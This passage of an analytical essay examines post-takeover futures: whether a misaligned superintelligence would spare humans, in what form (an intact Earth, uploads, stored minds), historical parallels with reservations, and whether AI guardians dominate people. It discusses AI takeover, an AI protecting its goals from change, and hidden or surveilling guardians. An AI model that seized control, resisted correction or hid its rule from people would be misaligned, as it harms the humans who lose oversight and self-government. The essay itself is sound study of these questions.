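Much depends on the 85% figure. Greenblatt expects an AI's motive for sparing people to come either from its own preferences or from someone else who rewards it for doing so, who might be aliens it meets or parties it can never meet. The latter would involve *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can't communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. Christiano had offered a stranger version, in which humans run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the kind ones. A real AI that suspected it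 was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Soares said that a related idea had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%, and attributed most of that chance to trade with aliens. If the other figures stayed the same, the AI would have a small motive to spare people, and that motive would be enough, in only 8–12% of takeovers. In nearly all the rest, the AI's industry would kill most people.

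The same reader showed how an AI could spare people and give them nothing more. Suppose it counts each human it kills as −1, each star that humans use as +10, and each star that it uses itself as +1,000. Killing eight billion people would be as bad by its count as losing eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion a little to avoid that. But it would never give them a star to use as they liked, because it would lose 1,000 and gain only 10.

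Levin, who disagreed with parts of Greenblatt's analysis, expects a much sharper split between outcomes where almost everyone lives and outcomes where almost everyone dies. His forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and futures in which a tiny fraction of humanity survives in zoo-like conditions. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

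Levin doubts that people would let an AI boil the oceans around them. They would fight, and either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths while they work, but deaths could rise suddenly once they fail. He compares the outcome to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

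The airliner comparison is weak because nobody chooses how many passengers survive a crash, whereas an AI could choose how many people to keep. The point about resistance is stronger. Greenblatt's large groups of survivors would have to be willing to live beside the AI that had just killed much of humanity, and the AI would have to believe they were willing.

### From an intact Earth to stored minds

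Keeping the Earth intact, with its oceans, wildlife and sunlight, would take more of the AI's resources than any other form of human survival. Greenblatt thinks that even this would probably take less than a billionth of what the AI could eventually have. Most of the loss would come from delay, because the AI would have to build its first industry more slowly or somewhere else while the expansion of the universe carried distant galaxies out of reach. According to Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), about four billion galaxies are still reachable, and one is lost every few years. A year's delay would therefore lose the AI less than one part in four billion. The Sun and its planets are a far smaller share, since four billion galaxies might contain 400 billion billion stars.

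An AI could give up fewer resources by wrecking Earth and keeping people in a shelter. They would still have their bodies, but the AI's machines would have to supply all their air, food and warmth. A commenter on Yudkowsky's argument pointed out that these would then be expensive to make, so an AI willing to pay a dollar for a person's survival might not pay for their place in the shelter. A shelter might therefore hold far fewer people than are alive today.

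Uploads need no air or farmland. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, perhaps less. Some people would welcome being uploaded, while others would regard it as death. Greenblatt counts it as death if the AI does it without consent and the person wouldn't accept it on reflection. The reserve could still be terrible if the AI uploaded everyone and then left them alone. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the first uploads to master their simulated world ruling it as dictators until the stars burn out.

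Storing humanity and reviving it later would take the fewest resources. Nesov suggests that an AI could digitise everyone at the start, build its industry at full speed, and then run the minds or rebuild the bodies when it was more convenient. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would keep copies of people's minds to sell to aliens. An AI that wanted to use even less might keep only genetic data and internet archives, and later restart humanity with AIs playing the part of the first human society, though everyone alive today would be dead.

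Cheaper forms of survival don't always make people much safer. The table shows how highly an AI would have to value human survival, in billionths of its total resources, if a rival could take everything:

| Chance that people build a successful rival | Intact Earth, costing one billionth | Uploads, costing one trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,001 | about 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 2 | 1.001 |
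| One in a trillion | 1.001 | 0.002 |

If the chance of a rival is one in a million, uploading everyone barely reduces the AI's expected loss from keeping humans alive, because nearly all of that loss comes from the danger of a rival. If the chance is one in a trillion, uploading reduces the loss by a factor of about 500.

But the form of the reserve also affects how much danger its people pose to the AI. People on an intact Earth have mines, laboratories and computers. Uploads can use only what their host allows, and Nesov suggests that the host could make them harmless by denying them direct access to the physical world, without altering their minds. Stored people can't build anything until someone revives them. An AI that cared only slightly about humanity would have good reasons to prefer storage, at least at first. Once its industry had spread beyond the Solar System, the delay would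 no longer matter, and giving the revived people a planet would take hardly any of its resources.

### Living well on a tiny share

Nesov thinks people will most likely live well but never regain control. If AI development continues on its present course, he puts the chance of extinction at perhaps 20%, and the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe at 2%. He gives another 1% to futures that warp human life in ways people wouldn't want. Most of the remaining 77% or so goes to permanent disempowerment.

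He argues that a superintelligence that had decided to keep humanity would have no reason to do it badly. Once it knows how to manage people's world well, doing so takes almost no extra resources, so the only limit is the matter and energy it sets aside for them. Within that limit, he expects it to run their world about as well as possible, which would include leaving them some problems to solve for themselves. He compares this kind of rule to the laws of physics, which constrain people without coercing them.

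People treat animals badly on factory farms because this makes meat cheaper. A mature superintelligence would need nothing from people, so it would have no such reason to make them suffer. Nesov compares humans in this position to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. He thinks people wouldn't let such a civilisation die out if saving it took trivial resources and was completely safe.

Even a trillionth of four billion galaxies is about 400 million stars, if a typical galaxy has 100 billion. An AI that gave people a trillionth of the weight in its values might not give them that much, since keeping them alive as uploads could take far less, but they wouldn't have to live poorly for lack of matter.

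People in a reserve would still lose the chance to grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, because that takes more matter than the reserve would have. Once the stars have burned out and energy is running short, the reserve's small share of resources would also limit how long people could live and how many of them there could be.

Nesov's argument depends on an AI that cares enough to keep people alive but not enough to share power with them. A commenter called this balance very fragile, because slightly less concern would mean extinction and slightly more would give people real power. The inequality suggests a wider range. If sparing people takes a billionth of all resources, an AI that values them at anywhere from a few billionths to a thousandth of the total would keep them alive and still take at least 99.9% for itself.

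Another commenter repeated Yudkowsky's comparison with a billionaire, and added that humanity has a poor record of protecting weaker peoples and other species. Nesov replied that a billionaire can't afford to help everyone who needs a few dollars, whereas there is only one humanity, and a superintelligence could easily spare the resources to save it. The commenter objected that humanity might matter no more to an AI than a single stranger does to a billionaire. Nesov agreed that his argument fails unless the AI cares at least slightly.

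He has some reasons to expect it would. Today's models learn from human writing, and companies then train them to behave well towards people. He also thinks the first AIs able to do research without human help might refuse to build a superintelligence until they knew how to make it share their values. If they succeeded, the superintelligence would share any regard they had for humans. But a commenter expected such AIs to speed up the work rather than pause it, in which case the superintelligence might inherit nothing from them.

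## What does the history of reservations and protected peoples show?

In the argument over Nesov's forecast, one commenter pointed to humanity's poor record of protecting weaker peoples. That record is the closest thing we have to evidence about life in a human reserve, because many societies have tried to govern themselves beside a power that could overrule or destroy them.

Native American tribes, the Sentinelese and the Amish have ended up in very different positions. The tribes govern reservations under laws that the US Congress can change. The Sentinelese hunt, fish and gather on an island in the Bay of Bengal that India forbids anyone else to approach. The Amish, a Christian group living mostly in the United States, set their own limits on technology.

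| | Native American reservations | The Sentinelese | The Amish |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | Selling or leasing most tribal land without federal approval, and at times much of self-government | Outsiders may not approach; the law forbids the islanders nothing | Whatever each congregation rules out, such as owning a car |
| Who enforces it? | The federal government | Indian police and coast guard, and the islanders' own arrows | The congregation |
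| Who can change the rules? | Congress | The Indian government | The congregation's baptised members |
| When does it end? | Whenever Congress decides | Whenever India decides | Whenever members change a rule, or for one person, on leaving |

### How the tribes lost their land

In the late 1820s, Georgia passed laws that overrode the Cherokee Nation's government. The Cherokee asked the US Supreme Court to stop the state, but in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall held that the Court couldn't hear the case. It could do so directly only if the Cherokee were a foreign nation, and he thought the tribes were better described as "domestic dependent nations". He wrote that their relationship to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian", and that they relied on its "kindness and its power".

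The ruling left the Cherokee without protection from Georgia, according to EBSCO's reference article *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*. A year later the Court decided in another case that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government forced the Cherokee west anyway, and thousands died on the journey, known as the Trail of Tears.

The Creek Nation had to move too. As the US Supreme Court recounted in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the government promised the Creeks a "permanent home" in what is now Oklahoma and said that no state would ever make laws for them there. The Creeks allied with the Confederacy during the Civil War. In 1866 the United States made them give up the western half of their land for 30 cents an acre and promised that the rest would be theirs forever.

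The greatest losses came later, in peacetime, through ordinary legislation. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the president could divide a reservation that a tribe owned in common into private plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it. The government could also buy the "surplus" land left over and open it to settlers.

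Supporters of the policy reasoned that Native Americans who ran their own farms would gradually adopt white ways and no longer need a guardian, according to the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*. But some of the plots were desert or near-desert, and many of the new farmers couldn't afford tools, animals or seed. Other supporters may simply have wanted more room for white settlers, as the Supreme Court noted in *McGirt*.

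Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, according to *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a page from FEMA, the US disaster agency. EBSCO gives 52 million for 1934. On either figure, they lost more than 60% of their land in 47 years. EBSCO adds that the government had declared 60 million of the lost acres surplus, and that by 1934 two-thirds of Native Americans had no land or too little to live on.

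Some tribes had a written safeguard against this. In an 1867 treaty, the United States agreed that the Kiowa and Comanche would not lose any part of their shared reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892, government negotiators collected 456 signatures for a deal to divide the land and sell the surplus. The government's local agent certified that the tribes there had 562 adult men, so 456 was enough. A later count from a payment roll found 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the deal 23 signatures short.

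The tribes also said that interpreters had lied about the terms, including the price, and in 1899 a council of 571 men protested to Congress. Congress still approved a modified version of the agreement in 1900, as one section of a bill whose title mentioned only a different reservation, in Idaho.

A Kiowa leader named Lone Wolf sued, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe. It therefore didn't matter whether there were too few signatures or the interpreters had been dishonest. The Court said it had to presume that Congress had acted in "perfect good faith". It also said the tribes should ask Congress to remedy any injury. By the time the Court ruled, the president had already opened the land to settlers.

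The treaty was quite well designed, with a clear threshold that anyone could check by counting. It failed because the party that wanted the land also decided whether the safeguard applied. Congress had little reason to uphold the safeguard, since settlers could vote and many Native Americans couldn't. Native Americans didn't all become citizens until 1924, and some states kept them from voting for decades after that.

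### Recovering rights without recovering the land

The policy changed once enough powerful people decided that it had failed. In 1928 an investigation led by Lewis Meriam shocked many readers with its account of conditions on the reservations. John Collier, a critic of the old policy, took charge of the Bureau of Indian Affairs in 1933. According to the National Park Service, he is best remembered for the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, which ended the division of reservations and supported tribal governments.

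The Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Lands* (2025) describes how Congress began ending its recognition of some tribes in the 1950s and 1960s, then turned to a policy of self-determination that gave tribes more control over their own affairs. A tribe's legal position could get much worse or much better within one lifetime, and Congress made the decision each time.

The Creek government barely survived all this. Congress abolished its courts in 1898. In 1906 it let the president replace the principal chief and limited the tribal council to 30 days of meetings a year. But Congress never formally ended the reservation, and more than a century later this decided the *McGirt* case.

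Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, was serving a sentence from an Oklahoma court for serious sexual offences. He argued that the state had no right to try him, because he had committed the crimes on the Creek reservation, where only federal courts could try a tribal member for them. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. It held that only Congress can end a reservation, that Congress "must say so" if it wants to, and that it had never done so for the Creek reservation, which includes most of Tulsa.

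Stubbornness and luck both helped the Creek reservation survive in law. In 1894, federal negotiators reported that the Creeks would not give up any of their land "under any circumstances". The negotiators settled for dividing it into private plots, which left the reservation's borders legally intact. In 1906, some members of Congress hesitated to abolish the reservation because they feared that an older law would then give part of the land to railway companies.

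*McGirt* changed which courts could try certain people but gave the Creeks no land, and Congress could still reverse it by passing a law. The tribe now has a substantial government of its own. At the time of the ruling, it had an elected chief and council, a police force, three hospitals and a budget of more than $350 million.

Courts have since kept the ruling narrow. In 2022 the Supreme Court decided, again by five to four, that Oklahoma could prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native Americans on reservations. The four remaining members of the *McGirt* majority dissented. The fifth, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, had died, and her successor, Amy Coney Barrett, voted with the state (KGOU, 2022).

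The outcome has been similar for tax. Alicia Stroble, a Creek citizen who lives on the reservation and works for its national council, argued that Oklahoma couldn't tax her income. NonDoc, an Oklahoma news site, reported that the state's highest court refused to extend *McGirt* beyond criminal law. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Skips Case Over Oklahoma Tax on Tribal Citizen* (2026). The Court gave no reasons, so it might still rule differently in a later case.

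Tribes have recovered much less land than rights. The Department of the Interior's *Three Million Acres of Land Returned to Tribes* (2023) announced the end of a ten-year programme that spent $1.69 billion. The title is a little misleading. *Land consolidation back on the agenda for Indian Country* (2024) explains that the government bought those acres from individual Native American owners rather than from settlers. Plots from the Dawes era had passed to more and more heirs until some had hundreds of owners and nobody could easily use them. Despite the programme, the Congressional Research Service still counts more than 100,000 such plots, 90 years after Congress abandoned the policy that created them.

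### An island that India leaves alone

India protects the Sentinelese by keeping everyone else away. Under a 1956 regulation and later rules, nobody may come within five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) of North Sentinel Island without permission. The rules don't restrict the islanders. They make arrowheads from the iron of wrecked ships, so their technology isn't entirely fixed. Estimates of their population usually range from 50 to 200.

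The main reason for the policy is disease. In 1880, Maurice Portman, a British officer, took an elderly couple and four children from the island to the colonial settlement at Port Blair. They quickly fell ill and the couple died, so he sent the children home with presents. The Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, numbered several thousand when the British settled there in 1858, and about 50 remain today.

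From 1967 until the 1990s, India itself sent official parties to leave coconuts and other gifts on the beach. In 1991, some islanders waded out and took coconuts directly from the visitors. The government later ended the trips, and officials now mostly watch from a distance.

Outsiders have broken the rules several times. In 2006 the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore. In November 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. A few months earlier, India had dropped one of the permits that foreigners needed for the island, although other laws still barred them from going. In March 2025 another American landed briefly, left a coconut and a can of cola, and was arrested after returning to Port Blair.

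The islanders have made it fairly plain that they don't want visitors. But they don't know that vaccines exist, that India claims their island, or that a coast guard turns boats away. They can't ask India to relax the policy or enforce it better. If officials tried to explain the choice, the meeting might start an epidemic.

People living under Tegmark's protector god, an AI that hides its own existence, would have a similar problem, since they couldn't petition a ruler they didn't believe in. A superintelligence would have less excuse than India for keeping people ignorant, because it could presumably tell them about the outside world without infecting them. If it didn't tell them, it would be because it preferred them ignorant.

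### Limits that people choose

Each Amish congregation, usually a few dozen families, decides which technologies its members may use and reviews its rules about twice a year. One may allow a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane but not in the house, where it might interrupt family life, while another a few miles away may decide differently. Yudkowsky's pedestrians on Old Earth would live under a roughly similar voluntary ceiling.

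The Amish can also leave. They baptise only people old enough to choose, typically in their late teens or early twenties. Someone who leaves before baptism can usually stay on good terms with the family, but someone who leaves afterwards faces shunning. Most young people stay, and the Amish population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today. A low technology ceiling can evidently last for generations without force, at least among people who share a faith and have large families.

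But the Amish depend on a state that tolerates them. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and it fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their children at home after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the requirement violated the fathers' freedom of religion. Chief Justice Warren Burger put great weight on the Amish record of three centuries as a self-sufficient and law-abiding community, and doubted that many other groups could make as strong a case, so a less admired group might have lost. The Amish lost a case ten years later, when the Court ruled that an Amish employer had to pay social security taxes.

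Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because some of the children had not been asked what they wanted. A child who hoped to become a pianist or an astronaut might lose the chance for good if school ended at 14. His objection applies to any community that accepts a ceiling voluntarily, because the second generation is born under it. The Amish can answer that their children are free to leave, although leaving is harder with only eight years of schooling.

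The Amish can let each congregation choose its own limits because nothing terrible happens if one chooses badly. If a congregation allows tractors in the fields, its neighbours can carry on with horses. A technology ceiling meant to prevent a rival AI couldn't be left to each community, since a single permissive community might be able to build one. People could still choose stricter limits for themselves, but somebody would have to impose the minimum limits on everyone.

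### How far does the comparison go?

Writers who warn about superintelligence tend to draw on conquest more than on reservations. Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire after starting with a few hundred Spaniards, helped by local allies, internal divisions and disease. These writers argue that a cleverer and better organised newcomer can take control without hating anyone, and that the losers' wishes stop mattering once the losers can't enforce them.

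Critics reply that such lists leave out the cases where no takeover happened. Most armies don't overthrow the governments that pay them, and most managers serve their shareholders tolerably well. This is a fair objection to using conquest to predict a takeover, but these examples are only partly reassuring, because soldiers and managers aren't much cleverer than the people who supervise them. The objection also has little bearing on what happens after a takeover, which is when any reserve would begin.

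Evidence from reservations is biased in the opposite direction, because only peoples who survived have reservations. The Beothuk of Newfoundland had died out by about 1830, after European settlers cut them off from the coast, so they don't appear in a comparison of how protected peoples live. Someone who looked only at the Creeks, the Sentinelese and the Amish would overestimate how often the weaker side survives.

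Motives may differ too. Settlers wanted the tribes' land for farming, whereas North Sentinel has little that anyone needs, which probably protects its people at least as much as the regulation does. A superintelligence with the resources of many stars might have as little interest in a reserve's land as India has in North Sentinel. But it would want Earth's materials most at the beginning, while its industry was still small, so the history of the American frontier may be a better guide to the first few years than to later centuries.

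The Creeks lost land in 1866 after siding with the Confederacy against the United States. A superintelligence might respond in the same way to people who helped a rival AI.

The biggest difference is in how people could recover anything they lost. The tribes' recovery depended on divisions among the powerful. Meriam could embarrass the government because many Americans believed it had a duty to the tribes. Creek lawyers could use the federal courts against a state because judges felt bound by old promises. An AI trained on human writing would understand an appeal to fairness but might not be moved by it. If it held all the power, people would have no separate court to appeal to. Like Lone Wolf after the Supreme Court's ruling, they could only seek redress from whoever had injured them. The system of many AIs that Peterson and colleagues prefer might offer something more like *McGirt*, if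 at least one strong AI cared about keeping promises to humans.

Congress also changed its mind repeatedly, which a superintelligence might not. An AI has a reason to protect its goals from change, since a changed AI would no longer pursue them. People might never face anything like the Dawes Act under an AI that started out wanting them to govern themselves. But if it started out with a mistaken idea of what was good for them, as some of that law's supporters did, it might never reverse its policy as Congress did in 1934.

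None of these differences apply if humans enforce the ceiling. The officials running Turchin's AI police or MIRI's treaty would have ordinary human motives, and voters or companies would press them to make exceptions. For those proposals, the history of reservations is direct evidence of what a government may do to people who can't vote it out.

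## How free would people be under each arrangement?

Whether the Sentinelese or the Amish are freer depends on what counts as freedom. Hardly anyone interferes with the Sentinelese, but India could land police on their island at any time, and few ways of life are open to them. The Amish follow far more rules, but they can vote to change the rules, and they can leave.

On the simplest view, people are free to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they want. Philosophers call this *negative liberty*, and Isaiah Berlin gave the most famous account of it in 1958.

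Another test is *domination*, which means living at the mercy of someone who could interfere at will, even if they never do. A slave whose master never gives an order suffers no interference but is still dominated. Republicanism, an old tradition of political thought unrelated to the American party, defines freedom as the absence of domination, or *non-domination*. Its leading modern defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit.

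People's freedom also depends on the range of futures they can reach. Someone alone on a desert island has no master and nobody to interfere with them, but they can't become a surgeon or found a city.

Bales distinguishes two kinds of power, which helps to separate these tests. Having *power over* people means being able to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. People have *power to* if they can do a broad range of things, and Bales is mainly interested in their ability to build a flourishing life. Interference is the use of power over people, while domination is having illegitimate power over them, whether or not it is used. The range of futures open to people depends on how much *power to* they have.

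Interference alone is a poor test of freedom because a ruler can interfere less without making anyone freer. Bales notes that one way to exercise power is to shape what people believe and want. For example, an AI that persuaded everyone not to want spaceships would never have to stop a launch.

### Why a kind master is still a master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) uses the test of domination to argue against building a friendly superintelligence at all. He starts from Minsky's remark that computers might keep people as pets. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but the dog runs and plays only because the owner allows it.

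On Pettit's definition, which Sparrow adopts, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax interferes with everyone who pays it, but it needn't dominate anyone if voters can repeal it and courts can review it.

The argument then has four steps:

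1. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can challenge its use and win. Against a government, their last resort is to overthrow it.
2. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
3. Only its own wishes would therefore keep it from harming people.
4. So it would dominate them, however kind those wishes were.

Sparrow concludes that people have a strong reason to stop research if it might really lead to superintelligence. He accepts that they might someday have to agree to become an AI's pets, but calls this prospect a "threat rather than promise".

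Sparrow also expects domination to change how people behave. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence, and might work to please it much as dogs and cats work to please their owners. They would also find it harder to plan while worrying about how it would react.

The eyeball test works only if people know who has power over them. In Tegmark's protector god scenario, people who didn't believe in the hidden AI wouldn't flatter it, so they would pass the test even though they lived entirely at its mercy.

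A defender of guardian AIs can't easily deny the second step, because a guardian that a few people could defeat couldn't stop them from building a rival AI. But it might be possible to build a guardian that no small group could defeat but humanity as a whole could remove. For example, it might shut down unless most countries renewed its licence every year. That could protect people without dominating them, if the guardian couldn't trick or pressure governments into renewing it.

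### Do the replies pass the test?

Some people would reject the test itself, because it is hard to name what you have lost if a guardian never stops you from doing anything. The test may also count too many people as unfree. A dozen of your neighbours could overpower you if they chose to, but few people feel enslaved by their neighbours. A republican can reply that the neighbours would have to answer to the police and the courts, whereas nobody would hold a superintelligence to account.

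Sparrow suspects that negative liberty appeals to writers on friendly AI partly because powerful technology companies and their founders fund much of that work. That might explain their view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. Someone who cares only about actual interference can reasonably worry about the guardian's reliability and ignore its power. This reply treats the test of domination as irrelevant, so it doesn't pass it.

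Goertzel compares his AI nanny with a government, accepting that having a boss is unpleasant but arguing that the alternative is worse. No individual today could defeat their own country's army, yet most people would still rather have a state than armed gangs. The comparison is strongest for people in dictatorships, who already live under a power they can't vote out. But even a dictator needs soldiers who obey and taxpayers who work, so the population can sometimes bring down the government by refusing. A guardian with its own robots would need neither soldiers nor taxpayers, so people couldn't bring it down that way. It might still dominate them even if, as Goertzel thinks, it is better than the alternatives.

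In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that a superintelligence could make non-coercion one of its aims, so that weaker minds' decisions remained their own. He compares this to physics: people obey physical laws in every detail, yet physics doesn't coerce their will.

The comparison with gravity is a good answer to worries about interference, because people can plan around rules that are stable and apply to everyone. But it answers worries about domination only if the rules also bind the AI. Nobody controls gravity, so nobody can suspend it for a friend or increase it for a critic. A superintelligence could do both with its own rules unless something prevented it.

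Consent can make power legitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this, and the coach uses the power to develop their skills and careers, so the coach does not disempower them. Humanity might similarly consent to a guardian by voting to install one.

But the players can leave the team, whereas people couldn't leave a guardian that controlled the whole world, and those born after the vote would never have agreed to it. Even the first vote might not happen. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, finds it hard to see where most people's consent would enter into the AI industry's plans for such a regime. By the test of domination, people who consent remain free if they can withdraw their consent. Permanent consent might make the arrangement fair, but it doesn't leave them free.

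The most promising reply is to constrain the ruling AI. Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then carries it out, like an executive serving a legislature. He thinks this isn't enough, because the AI could stop doing what they ask. He grants that people could remain free if the AI were designed so that it could never want to act against their interests, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also make it more dangerous if its idea of people's interests differed from their own.

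Pettit might not accept even a perfectly reliable limit of this kind, because he thinks people must be able to object when they believe their ruler has misjudged their interests. The AI would have to be unable to continue a policy that people had properly rejected. Goertzel's nanny has a rule against doing anything a strong majority would oppose, but the nanny itself predicts what the majority would say.

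The limits could also come from outside the AI. Bales notes that a group of AIs might build institutions that restrict what any member can do to humans, perhaps because some of the AIs care about people. This would pass the test if people could use the institutions themselves, as Creek lawyers used the federal courts. If only the AIs could invoke the rules, people would depend on the group's goodwill instead of one ruler's.

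### Six arrangements compared

The table applies the three tests to six arrangements. Some entries are guesses, because the original descriptions leave out a great deal.

| Arrangement | How often would people meet interference? | Would they live at its mercy? | What futures could they reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Rarely, though it would watch everything | Yes, unless they could challenge its rules and win | Very many, including becoming superintelligent, within each person's share of resources |
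| AI Nanny | Often for researchers, less often for others | Yes, for up to 200 years or longer | Comfortable but limited ones at first, and perhaps many more after the handover |
| Gatekeeper | Almost never, except for people working towards superintelligence | Yes | Human-level ones with good technology, but none that need a superintelligence |
| Protector god | Nobody could tell | Yes, perhaps without knowing it | Unclear, because people couldn't distinguish bad luck from a veto |
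| Human-run ban | Often for AI researchers and owners of many chips, rarely for others | Not if they could vote out the enforcers | Much the same as under a gatekeeper, but people could repeal the ban |
| Misaligned AI's reserve | Anywhere from almost never to constantly | Yes | Whatever fits within a fixed share of resources |

Only the human-run ban has a realistic chance of passing the test of domination, and it wouldn't pass for everyone. Under a treaty led by the United States and China, Brazilians would have no vote in either country, and Chinese citizens couldn't vote out their own government.

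### From the home to outer space

People might lose much of their privacy without noticing. A Sysop would see everything they did. A gatekeeper would have less to look for, but it might still have to look inside every computer, because a rival AI could start as ordinary software. An AI that watched people and told nobody would be easier to live with than human police, because neighbours and employers would never learn anybody's secrets. MIRI's treaty would leave homes alone, at least until a home computer could train a dangerous AI.

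Local law could vary widely under a gatekeeper that interfered only to prevent superintelligence. One town might ban cars and another money. But the gatekeeper would also let a local dictator torture opponents, which a Sysop would stop.

Being able to move elsewhere protects people from such rulers. A Sysop could guarantee this by refusing to let a community hold anyone by force. People in a reserve might be free to move between its towns but not to cross its border. But none of the six arrangements lets people leave the arrangement itself. An Amish teenager who dislikes the rules can move to Chicago, but an enforcer of a worldwide ban on rival AIs couldn't tolerate any place outside the ban, because people would build a rival AI there.

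Limits on research would directly affect few people, since most never try to build a superintelligence, but everyone else would lose discoveries that they would never hear about. The number of projects a gatekeeper blocked would therefore greatly understate the harm it did. That number would also fall as researchers gave up projects they knew the gatekeeper would stop.

The Sysop could let people enhance themselves to superintelligence because it would still control what they did with matter. The other five arrangements would probably have to limit self-enhancement, since a person with a greatly improved mind could become a rival or build one. A human-run ban on AI might not cover enhancement at first, but governments would have to extend it if brain implants or uploads became powerful enough.

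Expansion into space would be easiest under an AI guardian, which could send a copy of itself with every ship. Human governments would struggle to police a colony that radio signals took years to reach, so a lasting ban might have to keep people close to home. Such a ban could therefore leave people with a narrow range of possible futures, even though it protects them best from domination.

A guardian might let people do nearly anything except change its rules. Under the four AI guardians in the table, an appeal would succeed only if the AI agreed with it, and a misaligned AI would have even less reason to agree. Humanity would then have little influence over where civilisation went, which is what Bales means by disenfranchisement. Voters could repeal a human-run ban even if its enforcers disagreed.

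### What do people say they want?

In 2017, Tegmark surveyed his readers about some of these choices for the Future of Life Institute. He asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether life should spread into space and which of the scenarios in *Life 3.0* they preferred. The institute published a breakdown of the first 14,866 responses. These are weak evidence of public opinion, because the respondents chose to take part and were probably more interested in AI than most people.

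Recent polls have better samples but ask less specific questions. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, a critic of those futures, reports these results:

- 68% want humans to make all major decisions.
- 67% view a future run by AI negatively.
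- 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
- 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing.
- 45% want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.

At least 14% of the respondents therefore reject a world run by superintelligent AI but don't want to rule out superintelligent agents altogether. They may hope to have such an AI as a servant. Sparrow would probably reply that an AI powerful enough to ignore their orders would already be their master, even if it obeyed them.

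Other polls have found similar views. About eight in ten American adults think it is extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). More than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

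Much of that spread may come from how the questions were worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that 37% of people chose a middle answer when the Pew Research Center offered one. But all five surveys that Roser compares found that more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

Evidence from other countries is older. In a spring 2024 survey described in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026), majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text and images. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Such an authority would be much weaker than one able to enforce a worldwide ban.

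These results only weakly favour a human-run limit over an AI guardian, because pushing an imaginary button is easier than accepting inspections or giving up a better medical assistant. People might also answer differently if they had to choose between a guardian and a high risk of extinction.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about *handover*, or letting AI direct humanity's future. In the most detailed report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. They reason that once AI is clearly better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, it would be irrational or even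 unethical not to hand over control. An old company slide released during a court case described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Executives at rival companies had already spoken against handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

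Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in humans. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

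Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he denied wanting to surrender free will, writing that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He said society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency ...". He opposed letting AI govern but thought it was often desirable for AI to complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

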